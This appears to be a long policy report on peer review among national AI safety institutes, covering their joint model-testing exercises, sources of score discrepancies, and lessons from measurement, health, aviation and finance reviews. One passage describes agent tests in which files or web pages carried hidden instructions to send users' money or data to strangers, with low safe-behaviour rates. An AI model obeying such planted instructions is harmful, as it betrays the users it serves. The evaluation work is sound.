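The members don't have to settle every question before they start reviewing each other. In 2024, NRC staff proposed leaving advanced reactors out of the American mission, partly because the IAEA had no specific standards for them. The staff suggested that the visitors could cover these reactors in the policy discussions instead. An AI review could treat agents the same way until the Network finishes its planned work on them. Its policy discussions could also cover two of the questions that members left open in San Diego: whether evaluators should always explain how an ability could lead to real harm, and how flexible a report template should be.

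### A worked example

The guidance on separate questions for tuning and scoring shows how a review could work. Evaluators should not adjust their prompts using the questions on which they will report the final score. Otherwise the prompts may suit those particular questions, and the score will exaggerate the model's ability. The Network's guidance calls this overlap "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

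A review team could ask how the institute keeps the questions it tunes on separate from the questions it reports results on. The team would choose one recent evaluation and request the file that splits the questions into these two sets, the file's date, the labelled logs, and a record of who opened the reported set. It would then ask the engineer who did the work to explain what happened, since the written procedure may describe better practice than the institute followed.

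Suppose the institute had 150 questions about laboratory work. According to the logs, staff changed the prompt 14 times and measured every change on all 150 questions. The score rose from 41% to 60%, and the institute published 60%. Some of the increase is probably genuine elicitation, but nobody can tell how much.

The engineer might have a good defence, because following the suggested shares could have avoided a possible bias but made the result very imprecise. The institute might have kept only 35 questions for the final score. With a model that gets about half right, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way, compared with eight for all 150.

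The review team could ask for 40 new questions and run the final prompt on them. A score of 52% would prove little, because the margin of error on 40 questions is about 15 points, so the finding should be about the procedure. In the IRRS format, it would be a suggestion that the institute consider dividing its questions before tuning begins and recording who opens the final set. If the members had made this part of the guidance a requirement for themselves, the team could drop "consider" and make it a recommendation.

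The team should not insist on the percentages, which the Network calls a rule of thumb. With five questions for first experiments, 50 for tuning and 95 for the final score, the institute would have a clean test with a margin of about ten points. Its staff may well work this out themselves when they reach the question in the self-assessment, months before the visitors arrive.

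## What have the institutes' joint tests shown about checking each other's work?

Testing the same AI models together is the closest the institutes are known to have come to checking each other's work. The Network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In the first, Singapore's institute found that one of its scores was six points too low, and it noticed only because two other institutes had run the same test. Institutes can therefore catch faults in each other's methods, at least when they share their code and logs, but the exercises provide almost no information about how an institute is run.

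| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tests | Languages | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading, multilingual questions | 14 in one test | One published score per institute |
| Harmful requests, February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia in one language each | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 699 prompts | 10 | Mostly single runs |
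| Hacking, February 2025 | Britain | Mistral Large | 40 hacking tasks and 13,000 French prompts | English and Korean for the 40 tasks | Ten attempts |
| Agents: leaks and fraud, July 2025 | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks | 9 | Mostly single runs |
| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | Britain, EU AI Office, Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks | Not compared | Ten attempts |

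### A score that was six points too low

The three institutes in the pilot tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and their experts met every week. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the members knew that two of the three tests were probably too easy for the model, but used them because they wanted to learn how to test together.

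One of the easy tests was GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while Britain got 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the token limit, which caps how much text the model can write, and to parsing, in which a program extracts the final answer from that text. A model that reasons before it answers can hit the limit before it reaches the answer, and the marking program then records a mistake. A parsing program might also reject "$18.00" when the correct answer is listed as "18". After Singapore corrected its set-up, its score rose to 96.2%.

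Singapore's first score implied 101 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and its corrected score implied 38. So 63 of the 101 apparent mistakes, or 62%, came from the test rather than the model. The error rate implied by the first score was more than two and a half times the corrected rate.

The British and American results still differed by 1.6 points, with published margins of 0.6 and 0.5. If those margins are standard errors, the gap is about twice its standard error (1.6 ÷ √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 2), a borderline result that could be due to chance or to a small difference between the two set-ups.

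The second easy test, SQuAD2.0, consists of questions about short texts, some of which do not contain the answer. The model scored 82.7 in the United States' test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, but nobody had made a mistake. The Americans had asked the model to reason first and had spent extra time improving their instructions. The other two gave it basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. A reviewer should treat this gap differently from the one in maths, where Singapore's 89.9% was wrong. Britain's 73.3 was a fair result for a model with little help, but a poor estimate of its best performance.

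### Larger exercises with fewer independent runs

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested how two models handled requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round their safeguards. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. A third model marked the answers, and institutes with speakers of each language then marked them again. The human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English.

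Britain led the hacking part. The members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time afterwards. But it also removed a check. The pilot had exposed a fault because three teams each built their own version of the test. When one institute runs nearly everything, the others can mark the answers and read the logs, but they have no second score that could reveal a fault.

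The third exercise tested agents, and all nine Network members other than the United States took part. The Network published the results when it met in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks. Some asked an agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The two models tested behaved safely in 46% and 23% of cases on average.

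In the hacking part of the third exercise, three members ran the same tests on two models, E and F, and then changed one setting at a time, which is a much better way to find out why testers disagree. Model E solved about two-thirds of the tasks in Intercode, the easier set, and about a tenth of those in Cybench, the harder one.

### Why two institutes get different scores

After picking a model, a tester makes a series of choices before publishing a result, and the joint exercises include examples of almost every way those choices can go wrong.

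In the pilot, prompting accounted for most of the nine-point spread in reading scores. It mattered less for the agents. Extra instructions to reason lowered Model E's score on Intercode from 67.5% to 62%, but prompts had no statistically significant effect across all the runs.

Translation changes the prompt again, and sometimes changes what it tests. Canada's markers found that a Cantonese prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry no longer tested anything, because his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Singapore replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with an Indian one in the Hindi version of Kenya's fraud tasks, which made the tasks more realistic but slightly different.

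A model may also seem safe in a language because it is bad at that language. In the leak tasks, one agent did eight points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was mainly because it failed to carry out the hidden instructions, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. With plain questions, a model can instead seem less safe in other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe answers to 375 translated ones. Machine translation and marking by another model may each have contributed to the difference.

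Sampling settings can also affect results. A model chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. Model F's score hardly changed, probably because its other settings already ruled out unlikely tokens. Two institutes testing at different temperatures could therefore get similar scores for one model and different scores for the other.

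Tools and token limits matter especially when testing agents. The testers took away either the agents' Python tool or their command-line tools, and the agents usually found a workaround, such as starting Python from the command line. But without the Python tool, Model E used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode, and Model F 120 times as many. An institute with a tight token limit might have recorded many of these slow successes as failures. The limit in this exercise was generous, and doubling it made almost no difference.

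The number of attempts can matter more than any of these. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. An institute that tried each task once could have recorded either result for those 45, more than half the set, while one that counted the best of ten attempts would have marked them all as solved.

Graders can disagree even when the answers are identical. Japan's institute compared an AI judge with human markers on 400 Japanese answers from one model:

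| | Humans accept | Humans reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge accepts | 319 | 40 | 359 |
| AI judge rejects | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| Total | 319 | 81 | 400 |

The AI judge accepted 89.8% of the answers and the humans accepted 79.8%. This ten-point gap understates the problem, because the judge failed to flag 40 of the 81 answers that the humans thought unacceptable. Across the exercise, judges often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. Agents were harder to mark. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that the average disagreement with humans was about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other.

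Human markers aren't a perfect standard either. French and English markers reached different verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only one person marked the Telugu answers. Japan's markers could also see the AI judge's decisions, which may have influenced them. They pointed this out, and within about five months Singapore had moved the judges' decisions off the main marking sheet for the next exercise, so the exchange worked as an informal recommendation and follow-up.

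Institutes can differ even in how they calculate the final percentage. In the report on agents, the Canadian chapter gives one model's safe-behaviour rate in English as 57.1%, and the French chapter gives 60%. The French team may have left out answers that nobody could classify, since 89 safe results would be 57.1% of all 156 tasks but 60% of the 148 left if eight were excluded.

Not all of these differences need fixing. The Network's July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to score every model the same way, but lets them vary the prompts when they want to measure each model's best performance.

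### Mistakes that everyone shares

Three institutes can get the same score and all be wrong if they used the same broken test. The third exercise had several faults that comparing scores would not have revealed.

In one Intercode task, the instructions gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both agents failed all ten attempts, probably because the test environment could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. An automated scan found similar problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode tasks, which suggests that some of them were hard partly because the environment was faulty.

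The typing error had little effect on the total, since four attempts out of 790 are only half a percentage point. Faults in the test environment, which the testers discovered by reading transcripts, were a more serious problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Seah and colleagues think the affected tasks could still be solved by other means, but that the scores may be too low. Any institute that used the same tasks in the same environment would have had the same problem, and the consistent results would have been falsely reassuring.

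The report on the exercise also mistakenly swaps two models in its list of key findings. In the detailed analysis, Model E got worse as the temperature rose and Model F did not. UK AISI repeated the mistake in its summary, and it was still in the report that appeared as a paper in January 2026. Nine members had put their names to this work. Each probably checked its own part, but nobody seems to have compared the conclusions with the results.

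Shared software increases this risk. For Cybench, the institutes used a version of the test written by the American centre, although the United States did not take part in the exercise. Sharing tools is sensible for a small institute, but at least one team in a joint test should write its own version from the same description. The pilot came closer to this by using two software platforms, one British and one Singaporean. Writing a separate version takes time, but without one, agreement between institutes is much weaker evidence.

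### Who is able to check?

Taking part in a joint test does not show that an institute could have run it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to record what each member did. Britain and Singapore led and ran tests in all three exercises. Six others ran models in at least one. The reports don't mention Canada or Kenya running any.

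Kenya's role did grow. It marked Swahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. But Singapore ran these tasks and set the marking rules. Swahili was also among the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable, so the people best able to notice the errors had little control over the marking system. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

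The reasons for the gap are uncertain. Canada is a rich country and did much the same work as Kenya, so money cannot be the whole explanation. Either institute may have chosen its role, and the reports may leave out some of what they did. Still, an organiser of peer reviews would have to take the gap into account. Staff who have translated prompts and marked answers can judge another institute's marking, but they have not yet shown in public that they would notice a bad token limit. Both institutes did help to read the transcripts of the hacking agents, which is good preparation for that.

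### Tests before release, and what has followed

Britain and the United States have also tested models together outside the Network's exercises. In autumn 2024 they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. According to the institutes' account, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, engineers and subject specialists from both had access for a limited period and shared their findings with Anthropic. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together that December. In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) counted the Anthropic test and the pilot among "the first real signs of collaboration".

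These tests were closer to the institutes' most important work. All the models the Network has named in its exercises are open, so anyone with enough computing power can download them and repeat the test. Only people the developer gives access to can check a result on an unreleased model. Two close allies did this in 2024, but a developer may be less willing to give access to staff from ten governments.

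Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise that the Network had published by October 2026. The members have turned what they learned into written advice. The United States did not join the third exercise, but it remained part of this work and hosted the San Diego meeting, as NIST reported. Another exercise would be useful because the members now want to agree on how to test agents. The models tested in the first three exercises are also old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

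### Comparing results and reviewing an institute

An institute could report the same score as the others on a maths test and still have poor security, too few staff or a minister who rewrites its reports. A joint test examines only a result and the method behind it, so it would not reveal these problems.

Joint tests also tend to show technical work at its best. Participants know that others will see their scores, so they have reason to assign their best people and take extra care. The tests have mostly been public ones, and no developer or minister had much to lose from the results. A good performance shows what an institute can do when it tries, but its routine work may be worse.

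But a review without a joint test would have a serious weakness too. If a team had visited Singapore's institute in October 2024 and asked about its maths test, the staff, who had no reason to suspect the score, could have described a reasonable procedure with the same eight examples as the Americans used. Good reviewers might have found the fault in the logs if they had happened to pick that test. In the joint test, the two other scores made it obvious that something needed explaining.

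So a peer review of an AI institute should probably include a small joint test. A month or two before the visit, the host and two of the reviewers' institutes could run the same test on a public model, without first agreeing on the settings. The team would then spend part of its visit explaining any differences in the results, and would read a sample of transcripts even if the results matched. Measurement laboratories already combine comparisons of results with visits by reviewers.

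## Do peer reviews in measurement, health, aviation and finance offer a better pattern?

Measurement laboratories offer a better pattern than nuclear regulators for checking an institute's test results. Like AI safety institutes, the national laboratories that keep a country's standards of mass, length and time don't license anyone. Since 1999 they have accepted each other's results under an arrangement that combines joint measurements, reviews of how each laboratory works, and a public list of what each can do. International health reviews show how misleading a score can be. Aviation and finance reviews get much of their force from consequences that AI institutes could not impose.

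### How measurement institutes check each other

A manufacturer that exports instruments wants foreign regulators to accept its calibration certificates. Those certificates depend on the accuracy of the national measurement institute, so other countries need a reason to trust that institute. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up an arrangement to give them one, and the institutes' directors began to sign it in October 1999.

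CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (2003) is a technical arrangement between the directors of national measurement institutes. It is not a treaty and creates no binding legal duties. Directors sign with their government's approval, but their signatures do not commit other national agencies. Each institute remains wholly responsible for its own measurements. The AI Network could easily adopt this legal form, because its members would not need new laws to sign.

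#### Key comparisons

In a key comparison, several institutes measure the same thing, often an object that travels between them. An expert committee derives a reference value from their results, then reports each institute's deviation from that value and the uncertainty of the deviation, normally at 95% confidence.

Suppose the reference value for a weight is 40 micrograms above one kilogram, and an institute reports 70 micrograms above, a deviation of 30 micrograms. If the uncertainty of that deviation is 50 micrograms, the result is consistent with the reference. If the uncertainty is 20 micrograms, the institute probably has a fault or has overestimated its accuracy.

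Guidance from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which coordinates the arrangement, requires a detailed protocol for each comparison. The protocol covers how to handle the object and report the results, but not how an institute should produce the standard it is comparing. Institutes can therefore use different methods, so a fault in one method may show up in the comparison. The AI institutes gave up some of this protection when they agreed on prompts and software before their second joint exercise.

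If an institute cannot resolve a significant deviation, a note of it appears in the public database. The institute must then either withdraw the affected measurement service or state a larger uncertainty for it. The penalty is mild but well targeted, because customers learn which measurement to trust less and nobody has to judge the whole institute.

#### Quality reviews and the public database

A comparison covers one measurement on one occasion, so the institutes also review each other's management. According to BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023), each institute needs a quality management system that meets ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for calibration laboratories. A regional organisation of institutes reviews the whole system at least every five years, with or without a professional accreditation body, and can send peers to visit.

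A measurement institute also submits claims about what it can measure. Each claim names one quantity, a range of values and an uncertainty. The claim must describe the service that customers get under normal conditions. AI institutes would need the same rule, because a joint test may show their best work rather than their usual work.

Under the procedure in BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024), experts from the institute's region review each claim, and other regions can then examine it. The other regions have three weeks, with one automatic extension, to say whether they want to take part, and then choose their own deadline. A region that misses its deadline loses the right to continue. If reviewers ask for changes, the institute can resubmit the claim once through the official website, and one negative vote on the resubmitted claim blocks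 it.

Comparison results are the ideal evidence for a claim, but reviewers may also accept publications and reports of earlier visits. They ask for a visit when this evidence is insufficient or when they begin to doubt a published claim. A visit is therefore an occasional addition, whereas it is the main part of an IRRS review.

In November 2026 the database contained 26,448 accepted claims from 262 participants, 1,290 key comparisons and 786 supplementary ones, according to BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*. Many comparisons are small. One that appeared that month involved only Austria and Slovakia, which compared 20-kilogram weights. AI institutes could also check each other in pairs, without waiting for all ten members to organise an exercise.

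The system has its own problems. BIPM reports that regions submitted 311 new or revised claims for the 2026 review in chemistry and biology alone. BIPM's 2026 agenda for a temperature measurement group includes "difficulties and delays" in reviewing claims over the previous two years. The guidelines forbid institutes from splitting claims artificially and encourage them to judge success by the share of their services that the claims cover, presumably because some had been treating a long list of claims as an achievement.

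The size of the database shows that institutes use the arrangement, but not that it made their measurements more accurate. The institutes were already comparing standards before 1999, and the first provisional results drew on comparisons from as early as about 1988. The arrangement's text says its function is to extend confidence that largely existed already. AI safety institutes start with much less of that confidence.

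### What AI lacks

The biggest obstacle to copying this arrangement is that AI has no stable quantities to measure. A measurement institute can trace its results through a documented chain of calibrations to an international unit such as the kilogram, but no unit exists for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators cannot convert a score of 60% on one set of hacking tasks into a score on another set, and neither score measures how much harm a model could do.

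The models that AI institutes test also keep changing, because developers update the ones they host, and the tests themselves become saturated or leak into training data. The nearest equivalent of a travelling weight is an open model, because every institute can download an identical copy. Even then, differences in the software that runs the model can affect the score.

CIPM's rules let a committee decide that a comparison should have no reference value, for example when chemical measurements are hard to relate to international units. The results then show only the differences between pairs of institutes. Under this approach, the British and American maths scores from the AI institutes' first joint test would appear as a difference of 1.6 points, with a 95% uncertainty of about 1.5 if the margins the institutes published are standard errors.

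AI institutes would probably need this exception often, because an average can be a bad reference value for a model's abilities. Suppose three institutes give the same model the same hacking tasks and report success rates of 30%, 32% and 55%. If the logs behind the 55% show no cheating and another institute can repeat the result, the other two have probably failed to bring out what the model can do. If the institutes had been weighing the same object, the one with the odd result would be the first suspected of error. For tests of maximum ability, a better reference would be the highest score that another institute can reproduce.

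The list of accepted claims would transfer more easily. An AI institute might claim that it can measure, to within eight percentage points, an open model's success rate on a named set of cyber tasks with fixed limits on tokens and attempts. Other institutes would check its logs and its latest joint test before accepting the claim. If a later test showed a larger error that the institute could not explain, it would have to widen the margin or withdraw the claim.

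Nobody could yet write such a claim about how much a model helps a beginner make a biological weapon. The list would therefore leave out some of the institutes' most important work, and a long list would not prove that an institute is good at everything.

CCTF's *Guidelines for Planning, Organizing, Conducting and Reporting Key, Supplementary and Pilot Comparisons* (2018), written for institutes that measure time and frequency, describes pilot comparisons as a way to gain experience with new subjects and check how well a standard travels between institutes. The Network's three joint exercises resemble these pilots. The next step would be to repeat a comparison regularly and publish each institute's results in one place.

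Some members could get advice from colleagues within their own organisations. NIST, the American centre's parent agency, states in *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement* that it is a signatory. LNE, one of the four organisations in France's INESIA, also does this work. The temperature group's agenda lists an LNE staff member as presenting a protocol for reviewing claims about thermal conductivity.

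### Health scores and the pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) began its Joint External Evaluation in 2016. Countries already had to assess their own readiness for health emergencies every year, but their response was at first unsatisfactory, according to *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control*. The external evaluation is voluntary, and the national government leads it with WHO's support. 113 countries had completed one by the end of 2021.

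The evaluation produces scores, unlike an IRRS mission. It rates how well a country can prevent, detect and respond to threats, using 49 indicators in 19 technical areas, each scored from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the country has nothing in place, 2 that its ability is limited, 3 that it has developed the ability, 4 that it has demonstrated it, and 5 that it can sustain it.

COVID-19 tested these scores. In 2016 the United States scored 82% of the maximum and Bangladesh 46%, yet the United States later recorded about four times as many deaths per million people. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, especially when the United States has a much older population.

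*Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) used regression to estimate how recorded deaths in 91 countries varied with the score, both for COVID-19 and for other communicable diseases in 2019. It adjusted for differences such as age, access to health care and, for COVID-19, the strictness of government restrictions.

| Deaths per 100,000 people | Change in log deaths per percentage point of score | p-value |
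|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, first 3 months | +0.05 | 0.02 |
| COVID-19, first 6 months | +0.02 | 0.27 |
| COVID-19, first 12 months | +0.03 in the results table, −0.03 in the abstract | 0.19 |
| Other communicable diseases, 2019 | −0.03 | 0.003 |

If the logarithms are natural, a country that scored ten points higher had about 65% more recorded COVID-19 deaths after three months, and about 26% fewer deaths from other communicable diseases. By six months the link with COVID-19 deaths was no longer statistically significant. The paper gives opposite directions for the link at 12 months, but neither figure differs significantly from zero.

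The scores surely did not cause deaths. Countries with good laboratories probably recognised more of their COVID-19 deaths, which would make them look worse. The 12-month estimate also adjusted for testing, but 32 countries had no testing data. The study could include only countries that volunteered for an evaluation.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, similarly found no significant link across 96 countries between the overall score and COVID-19 deaths or the fatality rate. They adjusted for little besides age and urbanisation. Higher scores were associated with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia. However, their summary table gives an average of more than 276,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people, over a quarter of the population. Some of the data must be wrong or mislabelled, so the study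 adds little to the findings of Jain and colleagues.

Jain and colleagues suspect that the evaluation works better for familiar outbreaks than for a new disease. It focuses on whether a country has policies and systems, and much less on how good they are or how fast the country can expand them. Politicians also made many of the decisions in the pandemic, often outside the usual health agencies.

An AI institute could fail in the same way. It might earn a 5 for its written elicitation procedure and still miss what a new kind of agent can do, or a minister might ignore its warning. Reviewers of AI institutes should avoid overall scores, at least until they have evidence that the scores predict anything. They could collect that evidence by comparing their judgements with the results of the next joint test. Ten institutes are too few for a regression, but if the highest-rated one missed an ability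 that three others found, the rating system would need to change.

### Aviation and finance reviews with consequences

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how governments oversee aviation. According to Trager and colleagues, the audits cover a country's aviation laws as well as practical matters such as licensing and how the country deals with safety problems. An audit can identify a "significant safety concern", which means the state may be unable to properly oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air navigation services.

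ICAO does not ban anyone from flying, but governments can. The United States checks whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO standards and can keep out airlines from countries whose authorities do not. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. A government that falls short of the standards may therefore hurt its own airlines, including careful ones.

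A bad result can also bring help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. AI institutes could easily copy this. A member that did poorly in a joint test could host engineers from a stronger one for a few weeks.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews countries' defences against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its mutual evaluations compare a country's rules with 40 recommendations and separately assess whether the authorities achieve 11 outcomes in practice. FATF puts countries with weak defences on a public "grey" or "black" list, which can make foreign banks more wary of doing business there.

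Trager and colleagues cite evidence that both the aviation and finance systems work. Aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But better aircraft and navigation must explain much of the improvement in aviation, and the FATF figure measures compliance with rules, not money laundering. Trager and colleagues concede that FATF's effect on crime is hard to assess.

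FATF's separate assessment of outcomes is still a good idea for AI, because it addresses the weakness in the health scores. Reviewers could ask whether an institute has a rule for keeping test questions secret, and then whether any questions have leaked.

The strongest consequence AI institutes could impose on another member would be to stop relying on its tests, since they cannot close an airport or deter a bank. The International Electrotechnical Commission already manages peer reviews among the bodies that certify products and bars countries from repeating those bodies' tests. If the Network ever adopts mutual recognition, it could require a recent review and a good result in a joint test. Until then, a member that performed badly would risk little except its reputation.

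### The proposal to certify countries

Trager and colleagues drew on ICAO, FATF and similar audits in shipping for their 2023 proposal. Their International AI Organization would check that a country had put agreed standards into law and could enforce them. In one version, the country would have to license the most advanced models, the companies that train them and large data centres. A country that could not afford its own monitoring could ask the organisation to do it, but would impose any penalties itself.

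Trade restrictions against uncertified countries would give the certificate its force. One clever option in the proposal would require every certified country to write those restrictions into its own law. Governments often hesitate to punish a partner and hope that someone else will do it, but under this option the restrictions would apply automatically unless governments acted together to prevent them. Trager and colleagues also cite a study which found that treaties linked to trade were much more likely to achieve their aims.

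They acknowledge several difficulties. If a major market left, others might follow and the stronger version could collapse. Staff who set the standards might learn how companies train their best models, and rival states might try to use the organisation to get that information. The proposal reduces this danger by having governments monitor their own leading companies, but the organisation may then have to accept a government's advice on a standard without hearing the technical reasons.

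Great powers also have fewer interests in common in AI than in nuclear or aviation safety. The established nuclear powers all want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The leading AI states are competing with each other, and each would worry about what a certifier might reveal.

Chip controls also raise disputes over sovereignty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes barring countries without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that stronger measures, such as disabling chips remotely, would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power that importing countries will resist. An import ban would probably meet similar resistance.

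A certifier would also struggle to see all of a country's rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because many of the rules there are unpublished, and their absence from the record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence". A certifier would face the same problem with the secret American process for measuring models' cyber abilities.

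The standards could also go out of date quickly. In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested, as an example, licensing models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. About a year later, the proposal for chip controls described 10²⁶ as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, a hundred times higher.

For most of the Network's members, the main objection is the more basic one that certification would have to wait for powers many governments do not want to create. Trager and colleagues assumed that leading AI states would soon have domestic regulators, probably with licensing or something close to it. The EU now has a regulator but does not license models, while the British and American governments have chosen voluntary testing. A review of test methods could begin without those powers.

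| Scheme | Who is reviewed | Against what | Scores or publication | What follows a bad result | What an AI institute could borrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRRS | Nuclear and radiation regulators | IAEA safety standards | No score; host decides whether to publish | Recommendations and a follow-up, if the host invites one | Self-assessment, interviews, questions about independence |
| CIPM arrangement | National measurement institutes | Comparison results and laboratory standards | Numerical results in a public database | A note in the database; the institute withdraws the service or widens its uncertainty | Regular comparisons and a list of accepted claims |
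| Joint External Evaluation | Countries' readiness for health emergencies | 49 indicators | Marks from 1 to 5; published reports | No direct penalty | A check on whether reviewers' judgements predict performance |
| ICAO audits | Governments' oversight of aviation | ICAO standards | Formal finding of a significant safety concern | Other states may restrict flights; experts may help | Practical help after a poor result |
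| FATF evaluations | Governments' action against money laundering | 40 recommendations and 11 outcomes | Ratings and public lists | Grey or black listing | Separate checks of rules and results |
| International AI Organization (proposed) | Countries' regulation of AI | Agreed minimum standards, not yet written | Certified or not | Restrictions on trade in AI products and chips | Little until more countries have regulators |

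## What would a review cost an institute, and what would it add to its capacity?

All of these schemes use specialists' time, and AI institutes have few specialists to spare. A short review would take roughly 0.5% of a year's staff time at an institute with 100 people, and 4% at one with 12. A small institute could learn more from the visit than a large one, but it would probably gain more capacity by spending the same days on staff exchanges and shared software. The better argument for a review is that others need to know whether they can rely on an institute's results.

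### Staff and money

Britain's institute is the largest for which figures exist. The science department, DSIT (2026), reported in July that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. Computer Weekly reported that a minister said that month the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so later accounts will come from elsewhere. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government's backing at £360 million, about $480 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. Neither source gives the number of years the money covers.

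The American centre is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by two officials of its parent agency, lists funding of $11 million and a request for $28 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counts part of a government loan and puts the figure at about $15 million for 2026. The Associated Press story on ABC News gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, so the £360 million probably covers around six years.

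For most other members, the latest figures are those that IAPS collected in October 2024, before Australia had an institute.

| Body | Staff | Money | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £360 million, plus £120 million announced later | 2026 |
| US centre | Around a dozen in 2024 | $10–11 million a year, plus a loan | 2026 for money |
| EU: AI Office | Not given | €46.5 million to set up | 2024 |
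| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Not given | C$50 million | 2024 |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Not given | $37 million to set up | 2022 |
| Japan and France | Not given | Unclear | 2024 |

These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they can't be used to rank the institutes. The British and American figures are easier to compare, and they differ by a factor of about eight in both staff and money. But the American head count is two years old, and the centre has since gained and lost people.

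### An illustrative review

An IRRS team of 12 to 21 experts spends 9 to 15 days with the host, or 108 to 315 expert-days on site. The 2019 mission to Britain, with 18 reviewers over 12 days, took 216. These figures exclude the reviewers' preparation and the host's self-assessment.

An AI institute would need something much smaller. The design below is an illustration, not a published proposal. Five reviewers visit for five days, after a two-month self-assessment and one repeated evaluation, and two of them return a year later. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

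- Each person works 220 days a year. A large institute has 100 staff and so 22,000 working days, and a small one has 12 staff and 2,640 days.
- One member of the host's staff works on the self-assessment full time for 40 working days, and colleagues contribute another 20 days between them.
- The host and two of the reviewers' institutes each assign one engineer for ten days to run the same test on a public model.
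- The visit occupies four of the host's staff for five days, and checking the draft report takes five days more.
- Each reviewer needs three days to read the documents and two to travel. The team leader spends another five finishing the report.
- The follow-up visit lasts two days. Each of the two reviewers also needs one day for reading and two for travel, and the host spends ten days on it in all.

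| Task | Person-days | Share of large institute's year | Share of small institute's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear mission: reviewers on site | 108–315 | 0.5–1.4% | 4–12% |
| AI review: reviewers on site | 25 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| AI review: all reviewers' work | 85 | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Host: self-assessment | 60 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Host: repeated evaluation | 10 | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Host: visit and draft report | 25 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
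| Host: follow-up | 10 | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Host: total | 105 | 0.5% | 4.0% |

The reviewers' own institutes pay for their time, so the host pays only for the items in the last five rows. As the nuclear row shows, the IRRS format would not suit a small institute, because a team of 21 would outnumber a staff of 12 by nearly two to one.

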